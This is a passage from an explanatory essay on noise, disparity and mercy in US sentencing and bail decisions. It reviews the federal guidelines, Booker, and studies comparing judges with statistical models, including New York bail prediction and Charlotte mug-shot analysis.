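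Adding six levels roughly doubles a sentence anywhere in the table, so each level raises it by about 12 percent (the sixth root of two is about 1.12). The Commission therefore left out any fact that changed the sentence by less than 12 percent. It had tried a far more detailed scheme in its early drafts but found that the results were often illogical and that probation officers and judges would have had to settle too many small questions. Different judges would have settled them differently, which would have brought disparity back.

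The finished guidelines are a function of recorded facts, like the *f*(*X*) of a trained model, but people can read every step. The Commission assumed that important distinctions missing from past practice were probably rare, and that judges could handle them by departing from the range, which means imposing a sentence outside it on grounds the guidelines permit. Each guideline covered a "heartland" of typical cases, and judges could depart when a case differed significantly from the norm, an approach close to Aristotle's account of equity.

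### Circumstances that did not ordinarily count

The commissioners debated at length which facts about the offender should affect a sentence. Breyer reports that some people wanted age, employment history and family ties to reduce sentences, while others wanted past arrests to increase them. The Commission drew on the parole authorities' existing rules, which relied heavily on criminal record.

Its 1987 policy statements called many personal circumstances "not ordinarily relevant" to whether a judge should go outside the range. These included age, education, mental and emotional condition, physical condition, employment record, and family and community ties. Congress had described several of these as generally inappropriate reasons for recommending prison, partly to stop judges from imprisoning people for lacking a job or a stable family.

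These rules treated Tasioulas's four grounds for mercy differently. They recognized repentance through a two-level reduction for accepting responsibility, which shortened a sentence by roughly 20 to 30 percent. Judges could give this reduction for a guilty plea but did not have to. Illness could justify a departure only if it was extraordinary. Among circumstances that make the law hard to obey, coercion could count but financial hardship could not. In 1992 the Commission ruled out considering a disadvantaged upbringing.

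To get a sentence below the range, the carers in the burglary example would have had to show that their family responsibilities were out of the ordinary. Otherwise, the most a judge could do for them was choose the bottom of the range. *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) presents both sides of the dispute over such cases. Many people think caring for young children is a good reason to spare someone prison. But it has no clear connection to the purposes of sentencing listed in the statute, and a childless offender guilty of the same crime might find the leniency unfair.

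Judges under the guidelines, unlike a model trained on court files, often knew from the presentence report that a defendant had a sick child, but the rule was to give that fact little weight.

### Did the guidelines reduce disparity?

Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random. Over enough cases, each judge there should receive a similar mix of crimes and offenders, so a lasting difference in average sentences must come from the judges. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) used this to compare judges before and after the guidelines, with data on 77,201 cases from 26 court offices between 1981 and 1993.

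Simply comparing judges' average sentences would have exaggerated the disparity, because even two identical judges will have slightly different averages by luck, and taking the absolute difference counts this luck as disagreement. Anderson and colleagues corrected for it with a statistical model of sentence lengths in which each judge had his own underlying average. They estimated that the expected gap between two typical judges in the same office was 17 percent of the average sentence, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, and 11 percent, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The gap shrank less in months than in percentage terms because sentences got longer.

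Before the guidelines, judges tended to remain harsh or lenient from one period to the next, with correlations of about 0.7. The gap between the two judges therefore seems to have been mostly level noise, since passing moods would not have lasted for years.

Some of the reduction may have had other causes. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the minimum sentences Congress set for drug crimes in 1986 contributed substantially. The guidelines governed only about half of the cases in the courts in 1988 and 1989. Parole boards had also been evening out the time prisoners served, so the old disparity in announced sentences overstated the disparity in punishment.

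Hofer and colleagues also used random assignment, but they measured how much of the variation in sentences was due to differences between judges' averages. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity*, part of a 2004 review, reports their results. The share fell from 2.32 percent in 1984–85 to 1.24 percent in 1994–95 among judges in nine cities who sentenced in both periods, and from 2.40 to 1.64 percent in a group of 41 cities.

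These shares are not directly comparable with the much larger 21 percent in the 1979 survey. Real caseloads run from minor fraud to violent crime, so differences between cases account for much more of the total variation than they did among the survey's sixteen invented robberies and frauds. A difference of several months between judges can matter greatly to a defendant and still account for little of the total variation.

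Both studies also miss a lot of pattern noise. A judge who is harsh on drug dealers and lenient on fraudsters may have the same average as a colleague with the opposite habits. Hofer and colleagues call differences in averages the "tip of the iceberg". When they looked at each type of offence separately, they found that judges disagreed more than their overall averages suggested. Disparity between judges had even grown for robbery and immigration offences. In drug cases, the share of variation associated with the city rose from 6.2 to 12.7 percent, though changes in the mix of cases may explain part of this.

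Consistency was only half of the aim. The Commission pointed out in 1987 that it could have achieved perfect uniformity by sentencing every offender to two years in prison. Judges can become more consistent with one another while still treating quite different people alike.

### Discretion moved to prosecutors

The guidelines limited judges but left prosecutors free to choose charges and negotiate pleas. In a 1996 survey, about three-quarters of federal trial judges said that prosecutors had more influence on the final sentence than judges did. Only a prosecutor could request a reduction for a defendant who helped convict others, and by the mid-1990s nearly 20 percent of defendants sentenced under the guidelines received one.

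Prosecutors used their powers unevenly. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that in 2000 only about 20 percent of offenders who had used a gun in a way that qualified them for a separate mandatory penalty received it. In its 1995 data, black defendants made up 48 percent of those who qualified, 56 percent of those charged and 64 percent of those convicted under the provision. The Commission did not have the data to determine how much of these differences legitimate considerations explained.

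Some of this discretion replaced the leniency that judges had lost. Stephen Schulhofer and Ilene Nagel studied ten court districts and estimated that lawyers circumvented the guidelines in 20 to 35 percent of cases, partly to save time or reward cooperation and partly because they thought the prescribed sentence was too harsh. Both sides might agree, for example, to report a smaller quantity of drugs. The Commission's review calls the result a "hidden departure".

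Hidden departures from the guidelines corrupt the records that a model would learn from. Leniency normally changes the decision *D* but not the facts *X*, whereas lawyers who bargain over the facts change *X* itself. The file may list a dealer caught with 600 grams as having 400, along with exactly the sentence the guidelines prescribe for 400. A model trained on such files would learn the rule perfectly, because they contain no sign that anyone made an exception.

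### *Booker* and the return of discretion

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because they let judges use facts they had found themselves to raise a sentence above what the jury's verdict allowed. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. Judges still had to calculate the range, but they could then impose a sentence outside it based on the broader purposes and factors in the sentencing statute. Such a sentence is called a variance, as distinct from a departure, which the guidelines themselves permit. Two 2007 decisions, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, required appeal courts to defer more to trial judges and allowed judges to vary because they disagreed with the Commission's policy.

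Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, matched more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges and again relied on random assignment. Before *Booker*, a defendant assigned to a judge one standard deviation harsher than average received 2.6 more months in prison. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, the difference was 5.3 months.

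Yang compares a harsh judge with an average one, while Anderson and colleagues compare two judges picked at random. If judges' averages follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between two of them is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. Yang's estimates then correspond to gaps of about 3 and 6 months. The 6-month gap is larger than the 4.9 months Anderson and colleagues found before the guidelines, but average sentences had also risen and the samples differ.

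Ryan Scott's *Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity After Booker* (2010) studied ten judges in Boston. As Yang summarises it, the effect of the judge on sentence length almost doubled after *Booker*. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average sentences of the most lenient and harshest judges came to differ by more than two years. Scott called some judges "business as usual" because they went below the guideline range about as often as before, in around 16 percent of cases. Others were "free at last" judges, one of whom went below the range in 53 percent of cases.

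### Noise returning, or equity returning?

One reading of these results is that *Booker* brought back the disparity between judges that Congress had tried to abolish. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Booker Report 2012* (2012) found that judges were sentencing below the range more often without a request from the prosecutor, and that their rates of doing so varied more. Yang cautions that the Commission did not adjust for differences in judges' caseloads. But Yang's own study, which used random assignment, also found growing disparity and linked part of the increase to judges' demographic characteristics, which are not legitimate reasons for a sentence.

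The other reading is that judges could again correct rules that were too harsh or fitted a case badly. Moore (2012), testifying for the federal public defenders in *Statement of Raymond Moore*, argued that *Booker* had increased fairness and that judges had used their new discretion "moderately, even sparingly". In a 2010 survey, 75 percent of federal trial judges said that advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and only 3 percent preferred mandatory guidelines. Neither source is neutral, since defenders want shorter sentences for their clients and judges might be expected to like having more power.

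Disparity figures alone cannot show whether judges are responding to defendants' circumstances or to their own general preferences. Suppose two judges each sentence a hundred burglars, ten of whom care for a sick child, and the mandatory rule gives everyone 24 months. When the rule becomes advisory, Judge A gives the ten carers no prison time and Judge B changes nothing. Their averages are then 21.6 and 24 months, a gap of 2.4 months. The gap would be the same if Judge A had taken 2.4 months off every sentence because she dislikes long terms. If both judges had spared the carers, there would be no gap, even though both would be showing mercy that the mandatory rule had prevented.

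A better test would use individual cases in which researchers know about the offender's family circumstances, illness and upbringing. If judges were again exercising equity or mercy, sentences below the range should go mainly to people with such grounds for leniency, and a judge should treat two people with the same ground similarly. If the reductions had little connection to anything about the offender, that would support reading them as noise.

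The increase from 16 to 53 percent in Boston is too large to put down to mood or to consist only of rare exceptions. Some "free at last" judges may have thought that the guidelines were too severe for whole classes of crime. *Kimbrough*, for instance, allows a judge to reject the rule for crack cocaine in every crack case. A judge who does this disagrees with the rule itself, rather than correcting a sound rule for an unusual person. But a defendant in the same courthouse whose judge accepts the rule would still experience the difference as bad luck.

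### Departures disappear and averages return

In November 2025 the Commission removed most departures from the guidelines. Judges used to calculate the range, consider departures and then consider the statute's broader factors. Departures had lost much of their importance as judges came to rely on variances, and judges now go straight from the range to the statute. Reductions for helping prosecutors remain. The old statements that family ties and employment were "not ordinarily relevant" governed departures, so they lost their function. A judge can now consider a defendant's sick child simply as part of what the statute calls "history and characteristics", although variances had allowed this since 2005. In fiscal year 2024, the last full year of data before the change, fewer than half of federal sentences fell within the guideline range. Some of the rest were reductions that prosecutors had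 requested.

As the range has lost influence, the Commission has offered judges averages directly. Since 2021 it has provided an online tool called Judiciary Sentencing Information (JSIN). A user enters the guideline for the crime, the offence level and the criminal history category. The tool shows how judges across the country sentenced defendants who matched on all three over the last five fiscal years, excluding those who received a reduction for helping prosecutors.

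JSIN's average length of imprisonment includes only defendants who received some prison time, so it leaves out people given probation alone, as the Commission's main estimates did in 1987. Suppose ten defendants match a judge's entries, and four received probation while six received 20 months. The average length of imprisonment is 20 months, but the average over all ten, counting probation as zero, is 12. The tool also shows the percentage imprisoned, so a careful judge can notice the difference, but a judge who looks only at the average will take 20 months as normal for the whole group.

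The three entries also don't distinguish a carer from anyone else with the same offence level and record. If a carer received probation because of a sick child, the tool counts the case among those that avoided prison but doesn't show why.

Judges who consult the tool may also change its later results. When a judge moves a sentence toward the displayed average, that sentence enters the next five-year sample and pulls the new average toward the old one. Judges would then agree more, but their errors would also become more correlated, and the average would become weaker evidence of what judges think when they decide independently.

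## New York bail: a model of the judges that beat the judges

No one could check whether the average sentences behind the federal guidelines were better than the individual sentences that went into them, because there is no independent record of the right sentence. Predictions are easier to check because the predicted event either happens or doesn't, and psychologists have used such outcomes to compare experts with formulas that imitate them.

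### Formulas that outpredict the experts they copy

In a well-known 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg compared clinicians with formulas fitted to their judgments. Twenty-nine clinicians had read eleven personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether the patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg weighted the scores to reproduce that clinician's judgments as closely as possible, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The correlation with the diagnoses averaged 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the formulas.

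Another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, called this technique judgmental bootstrapping. In 2008, Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth reviewed five decades of similar studies and found that, on average, the formulas predicted better than the people they imitated.

To see how a copy can outdo the original, write an expert's judgment as *J* = *M* + *e*, where *M* is the formula's output and *e* is whatever the formula fails to reproduce. Let *y* be the outcome and *R* the correlation between *J* and *M*. Least-squares fitting makes *e* uncorrelated with *M*, so

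corr(*J*, *y*) = *R* · corr(*M*, *y*) + √(1 − *R*²) · corr(*e*, *y*)

If *e* is pure noise, the last term is zero and the expert's correlation with the outcome is only *R* times the formula's. But the expert can beat the formula even if *e* is only slightly informative. If *R* is 0.9 and the formula's correlation with the outcome is 0.31, the expert matches the formula once *e*'s correlation with the outcome reaches 0.07.

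Dawes showed in 1979 that the formulas could succeed without capturing anything subtle about the experts. On Goldberg's patients, formulas with random weights of the right sign had an average correlation of 0.30, about as good as the clinicians' own formulas. Equal weights did better, at 0.34. The useful information the formulas took from the clinicians may therefore have been mostly the sign of each weight.

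Goldberg's clinicians had only the test scores, so *e* could not contain any unrecorded facts. Judges meet the defendant, so unlike the clinicians, they should have an advantage over a formula.

### The predicted judge

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) covers 758,027 defendants who faced this decision in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 percent of them, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date. The data included each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, as well as any earlier missed court dates. Judges also saw how defendants behaved and what they wore, which the data did not record.

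Kleinberg and colleagues write *x* for the recorded facts and *z* for everything else that influences the judge, from the defendant's demeanour to the judge's own mood. In the notation above, *z* combines the unrecorded facts *U* with the noise *ε*. The judge estimates the defendant's risk as *h*(*x*, *z*) and releases the defendant if the estimate is below some threshold. The average of this estimate over all defendants with the same recorded facts is E[*h*(*x*, *z*) | *x*], which depends only on *x*.

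Researchers can observe the judge's decision but not the estimate behind it. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained a model, which they call the predicted judge, to predict from *x* alone how likely judges were to jail each defendant. They ranked defendants by its predictions, without giving it data on who had missed court.

A judge who used *z* as well as possible to prevent missed court dates would do at least as well as this ranking at the same jailing rate, because she could ignore *z* and follow the ranking. If the ranking does better than the actual judges, they must be using *z* badly for that purpose.

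Suppose 100 defendants have a history of missing court, and 40 of them would miss their next date. Another 100 have clean records, and 10 of them would miss theirs. Judges jail 30 people from the first group and 10 from the second, choosing within each group by mood alone. On average, they jail 12 + 1, or 13, of the people who would have missed court. The predicted judge, a model of the judges' decisions, gives everyone in the first group a 30 percent chance of jail and everyone in the second a 10 percent chance. It therefore jails 40 people from the first group and none from the second, and 16 of those 40 would have missed court. It does better than the judges because it applies their own tendency without exceptions. If the judges could read demeanour well enough to pick out 15 people who would miss court in the first group and 3 in the second, they would jail 18 such people, 2 more than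 the model.

### Halfway to the risk model

To run this comparison on real cases, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that New York's courts assign defendants to judges roughly at random within each courthouse, month and day of the week. They divided the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9 percent of defendants. The next most lenient fifth jailed another 6.6 percent of all defendants and had 9.9 percent fewer missed court dates.

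The researchers then took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated jailing more of them, in the order given by the predicted judge. They repeated the simulation with a second model, which they had trained on the actual behavior of released defendants to predict missed court dates.

| Who chooses the extra defendants to jail | Extra jailing needed for 9.9% fewer missed court dates | Reduction in missed court dates from jailing 6.6 points more |
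|---|---|---|
| Second fifth of judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Predicted judge | 4.7 points | 13.4% |
| Model of defendants' risk | 2.8 points | 20.1% |

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that jailing by the predicted judge achieves roughly half the gain of jailing by predicted risk. In this comparison, that holds for the jailing rate, which the predicted judge lowers by 1.9 points and the risk model by 3.8. For missed court dates, the predicted judge achieves only about a third of the risk model's gain.

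Both models use the same recorded facts, so the difference between them reflects how judges weigh those facts on average. The first part of the gain came from removing the judges' inconsistency, and the rest came from correcting a bias that the predicted judge had learned from them.

The judges were least predictable with high-risk defendants. Nearly all defendants with a low risk of missing court had a low predicted chance of jail, but among the riskiest, some had a high chance and others were treated much like low-risk defendants. The second fifth of judges could have drawn all their extra detainees from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

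To test whether the predicted judge did better only because it pools many judges, Kleinberg and colleagues trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. Each of these models also outperformed the actual judges. A model of a single judge removes occasion noise and her response to unrecorded facts. It retains level noise and the stable part of pattern noise, because it reproduces her general harshness and her usual way of weighing the recorded facts. However, the study compared each model with groups of judges, not with the particular judge it was trained on.

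Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the main analysis on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban US counties, where most courts also consider the risk of a new crime. The predicted judge again did better than the judges. They conclude that the unrecorded variables "create noise, not signal". This result supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that mood, misreading or some other goal outweighed whatever useful information the judges had. A judge might learn something valuable from a defendant's lawyer and still do worse than the model because her decisions vary so much for other reasons.

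### The missing outcomes of jailed defendants

Researchers know whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether a jailed one would have. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem because the judges' decisions determine which cases have an outcome, or label.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" gives the example of gang tattoos. Suppose judges can see that some young defendants have a tattoo that indicates high risk, and never release them. The data do not record tattoos, and a model can learn how young defendants behave after release only from those without one. It may then recommend releasing all young defendants, which will wrongly look safe in an evaluation that assumes the jailed ones would behave like the released ones.

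The contest between the judges and the predicted judge largely avoids this problem, because in it the predicted judge jails only people whom lenient judges had released, and their outcomes are known. The contest does assume that lenient judges are no better than others at using unrecorded facts to choose whom to release. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model on the defendants whom lenient judges released and using it to predict the behaviour of those released by stricter judges. If lenient judges were better at this, the stricter judges' defendants should have missed court more often than predicted, but the predictions were close to the actual rates.

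A broader simulation replaces all the judges' decisions with the risk model's ranking. It produces 24.7 percent fewer missed court dates at the same release rate, or about 42 percent fewer people in jail with the same number of missed dates. These estimates depend on assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done if released. Even on the extreme assumption that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, 58 percent of the reduction in missed dates remains, mainly because much of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released.

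Noise among judges is useful here because if they all jailed the same kinds of people, no one would learn how those people behave when released. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* makes a related point about hiring. In its model, noisy decisions can help a learning algorithm overcome the biases of the people who made them, although reducing the bias is more plausible than eliminating it. This benefit requires data on outcomes as well as decisions.

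### When mercy counts as a misprediction

In New York, decisions were evaluated by whether defendants came to court. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant because the defendant cares for a sick child will therefore seem to have predicted poorly, even if she knew the risk.

Suppose 100 defendants are high-risk, each with a 40 percent chance of missing court, and another 100 are medium-risk, each with a 20 percent chance. Judges weigh this risk against the harm that jail would do to the defendant's family. They release only the ten high-risk defendants who care for a sick child, but all fifty medium-risk defendants who have any dependants. Family circumstances are not recorded and don't affect who comes to court.

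| | High-risk defendants jailed | Medium-risk defendants jailed | Missed court dates prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 90 | 50 | 36 + 10 = 46 |
| Predicted judge | 100 | 40 | 40 + 8 = 48 |

None of the variation in these judges' decisions is noise, but the predicted judge still does better than they do on missed court dates. It jails all ten carers. In the medium-risk group it can't identify who has dependants, so about half of the forty people it jails there will have them. A count of missed court dates doesn't distinguish variation caused by the judges' compassion from variation caused by their bad moods.

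Kleinberg and colleagues call this danger omitted payoff bias: the comparison leaves out something the judges care about. Their main reply is that they chose bail because the law limits judges to a prediction. They say it would be foolish to make the same argument about sentencing, where deterrence, retribution and remorse also matter but researchers don't measure them. On this view, a New York judge who releases a risky defendant out of compassion has made a legal mistake, and the comparison should count it as one.

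The researchers also looked for other goals that might explain the judges' choices. Jailing defendants by their predicted risk of missing court would also have reduced rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13 percent, so the judges were not accepting more missed court dates to prevent violence. The gains also did not depend on jailing a larger share of Black and Hispanic defendants, since the gains barely shrank when the researchers prevented any increase in those shares.

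The data did not record employment or family status, so Kleinberg and colleagues used a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia to address these factors. Researchers there gave eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. These judges moved their decisions towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing risk against other goals would have had no reason to change.

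The experiment shows that the predictions influenced judges, but not that risk was all they cared about, so it is only weak evidence that judges in New York weren't showing mercy. Judges may follow official guidelines because doing so protects them from blame if a defendant disappears. A judge who learns that a defendant is riskier than she thought might also change her decision and still care about his family.

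### A test that allows for preferences

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) proves that the problem has no purely statistical solution. Any pattern of decisions is consistent with perfect predictions if every fact about a defendant may affect how much a judge minds jailing him, or if nothing is assumed about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Rambachan also points out that Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume, because they pooled judges, that all the judges had the same preferences and the same kind of private information, and that their preferences did not depend on the defendant's characteristics.

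His own test examines one judge at a time and needs weaker assumptions. A researcher first decides which recorded facts, such as race and age, may affect the judge's preferences. Among defendants who are alike on those facts, the judge should not release people who are riskier than the people she jails. Suppose 45 percent of the high-risk defendants she released missed court, while at most 30 percent of some lower-risk group she jailed would have missed court if released. No threshold for jail and no private information about risk could justify both decisions. The 30 percent limit comes from the court attendance of similar defendants, many of whom were released by more lenient judges.

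*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases. It found that at least 20 percent of them made systematic mistakes when the test allowed for preferences about race and age, and at least 32 percent when it allowed for preferences about race and whether the charge was a felony. These are lower bounds because a judge can pass the test and still predict badly. Both figures are corrected for testing many judges at once, and without that correction they would be 48 and 56 percent.

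The clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the riskiest or safest fifth. The judges reacted too little to the difference in risk between these two groups. The test found no mistakes among defendants of medium risk.

The test still assumes that unrecorded facts may change a judge's estimate of risk, but not how much she minds jailing the defendant. Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as an example of a fact that could violate this assumption. The judges in the table above could fail the test, because the high-risk carers they released were more likely to miss court than the medium-risk defendants they jailed. So a judge who fails has either mispredicted the risk or acted on a preference that the researchers assumed she did not have.

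The results also give a reason not to replace judges in every decision. Rambachan estimates that, for judges who failed the test, automating only the decisions at the extremes of risk would never worsen a combined measure of missed court dates and detention, and could improve it by up to 20 percent. Automating all of those judges' decisions could worsen it by up to 25 percent, depending on the weight given to unnecessary detention.

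### Judges who override an algorithm

An average over all judges can hide a few who use unrecorded facts well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for such judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Bail judges there receive a risk score with a recommendation to release or detain, and they often override the recommendation. For each judge, the researchers estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if she had followed the scores while releasing the same proportion of people. They held the release rate constant so that a judge wouldn't compare badly with the algorithm merely because she was more lenient.

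Overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The two groups had similar demographics, politics and experience, though the less skilled judges were much more likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups also used the recorded facts in much the same way, overriding the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues then repeated the bootstrapping comparison by training a model to predict the judges' decisions from recorded facts. The less skilled judges did worse than the model, as New York's judges had, but the skilled judges did better. Replacing the skilled judges with a model of their average decisions would therefore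 lose useful information.

In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to require money bail. They were also more likely to order treatment or counselling as a condition of release. The less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of risk. They also showed occasion noise with an identifiable cause, becoming more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

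Skilled judges used some facts, such as mental illness and poverty, that could also be grounds for compassion. Angelova and colleagues measured only whether using these facts improved predictions. A judge who released a mentally ill defendant because jail would be cruel to him, knowing that he would probably miss court, would have lowered her score. The researchers found similar results among defendants of different races, ages and education levels. This makes it less likely that the judges were pursuing some other goals, but grouping defendants this way doesn't show whether a judge had grounds for mercy in a particular case.

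The skilled tenth of judges could be found only because defendants' later behaviour provided a standard independent of the judges. The decisions of that tenth alone would not have shown that their departures from the average were better than anyone else's.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Generative models can also outperform the people they imitate. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the next move in recorded chess games. The model sometimes played better than every player in its training data, which they call transcendence. They prove that a low temperature setting can produce this effect.

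Such a model gives each move a probability and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, *T*, changes the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose that in some position, players find the good move 40 percent of the time and otherwise make one of six blunders, each 10 percent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these proportions. At 0.5, the good move's share rises to 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the model plays the good move almost every time.

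The method works here because the players make different blunders. If they all made the same blunder 60 percent of the time, lowering the temperature would make the model blunder almost every time. At very low temperatures the model plays the most common move, so a brilliant move that only one player in a hundred finds would disappear, as the carers' leniency did in the burglary example.

A 2025 follow-up by Natalie Abreu and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, calls this cancelling of scattered errors "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a model can outperform the people it learns from. In "skill selection", the model learns from different experts on the subjects each knows best. In "skill generalisation", it combines what they know to answer questions that none of them could answer alone. The predicted judge in New York relied on something like denoising. Selection would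 have required a way to tell from the recorded facts which cases called for a skilled judge's view, but in Angelova and colleagues' data, skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm for much the same defendants.

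## Charlotte bail: a model of the judges that learned faces

New York's bail data did not record what defendants looked like, so the predicted judge could not learn how judges responded to their appearance. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied bail in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, using mug shots that the sheriff posts online. Filtering three years of arrests left 51,751 cases, and judges jailed the defendant in about 23 percent of them. Judges there decide within a day or two of the arrest, so the mug shot is a reasonable stand-in for the defendant's face in court. In the notation above, adding the mug shot moves part of *U*, the unrecorded facts, into *X*.

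### What a mug shot predicts

Ludwig and Mullainathan trained two models to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant. One used the defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, and the other was a neural network that used only the pixels of the mug shot. Accuracy was measured by how often a model gave a randomly chosen jailed defendant a higher predicted chance of jail than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing would do this 50 percent of the time. The two models combined did it 78 percent of the time, and the face network alone 62.5 percent. By this measure, the face accounts for 12.5 of the 28 points gained over guessing, or 45 percent. By another measure, the share of variance explained, it accounts for 3 points out of 11, or about 27 percent.

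These are shares of the predictable variation, and the headline figure of a quarter to nearly half comes from them. Most of the variation in the judges' decisions was not predictable from the data.

Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the face network's predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. The comparison is uneven, because the network combines everything in the photograph that helps to predict jail, while the type of crime is a single fact. The photograph reveals sex, for example, and judges jailed men 10.2 points more often than women.

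Familiar prejudices explained only part of what the network had learned. Ludwig and Mullainathan paid people to rate the mug shots for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists have linked to snap judgments: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also asked people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed, to capture anything viewers could notice but not name. The guesses were right 51.4 percent of the time. Together, sex, age, race, the ratings and the guesses explained only 22 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. Adjusting for them reduced the link between the predictions and the judges' decisions by only about a tenth.

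### Do faces track real risk?

Judges in North Carolina are supposed to consider the risk that a defendant will flee or commit another crime. If faces reveal that risk, judges might be right, in this narrow sense, to respond to them. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether faces reveal the risk of rearrest.

Judges' detention rate rose by 0.61 points for each one-point increase in a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest, and by 0.70 points for each one-point increase in the face network's prediction. If judges responded to faces only as signs of rearrest risk, rearrests would rise by 0.70/0.61, or 1.14 points, for each one-point increase in the face network's prediction. Among released defendants, rearrests rose by 0.61 points, a little over half that amount.

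No one knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But for the figure to reach 1.14 among all defendants, the link between face and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among the jailed as among the released. Ludwig and Mullainathan consider that implausible and tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors. Faces were somewhat related to rearrest, though police may respond to the same faces when choosing whom to arrest. The test also leaves out flight, the other risk that judges may lawfully consider.

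### Putting the pattern into words

A neural network contains too many numbers for anyone to read off what it has learned about faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore used a second system, trained on the mug shots, to generate realistic synthetic ones. They changed a synthetic face in small steps, each chosen to raise the predicted chance of jail as much as possible while keeping the face plausible. In one sequence, the predicted chance rose from 13 percent to 41 percent. The first and last faces differ mainly in features that affect the prediction, whereas two real people would also differ in many irrelevant ways.

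To avoid projecting their own ideas onto the pairs, the researchers showed them to 54 paid participants, who guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of jail and then learned the answer. The participants began at little better than chance and reached 67 percent accuracy after 30 pairs. When asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40 percent described how well-groomed the person was.

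Ludwig and Mullainathan then trained a new network on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming, and repeated the exercise. This time the most notable answer was that one face was heavier or fuller, which came up in about 22 percent of comments.

Other participants rated the real mug shots for both features, and the researchers compared these ratings with the judges' decisions. Judges jailed the least groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best groomed quarter, and the least heavy-faced quarter 7 points more often than the most heavy-faced. Both gaps are larger than the gap between defendants facing violent and nonviolent charges. But the two features and all the familiar ones explain only 27 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the rest is error, and some is probably a response to facial features that nobody has yet named.

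When asked what drives bail decisions, fifteen staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society mentioned nothing about appearance except race. Their guesses about particular mug shots were about as accurate as the network's but seemed to draw on different information. Judges may be equally unaware of what they respond to, and if so, asking them for their reasons would not reveal it.

Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim that grooming or a heavy face causes a judge to release someone, because either could stand in for something else the judge noticed. They found no sign that the features were simply proxies for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which they showed participants criminal records with randomly altered faces, and the participants chose to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced more often. This is evidence that the features affected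 the participants' decisions, but weaker evidence that they affect real judges' decisions.

### Why shared influences survive averaging

Averaging over the judges cancels their differences but keeps what they share. Suppose cases are assigned to judges at random. If half the judges are five percentage points more likely to jail a defendant who looks unkempt and the other half are five points less likely, the model learns no effect of grooming. If all the judges are five points more likely to, the model learns a five-point effect.

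An influence must also be linked to something in the model's data, as a football loss is to the hearing date.

| Influence on the judges | Data given to the model | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| All are harsher on unkempt defendants | Mug shots | A penalty for being unkempt |
| Half are harsher on them, half milder | Mug shots | Nothing about grooming |
| All are harsher after a football loss | Mug shots, no dates | A slightly higher rate for everyone |
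| All are harsher after a football loss | Hearing dates and results | A penalty for being heard after a loss |

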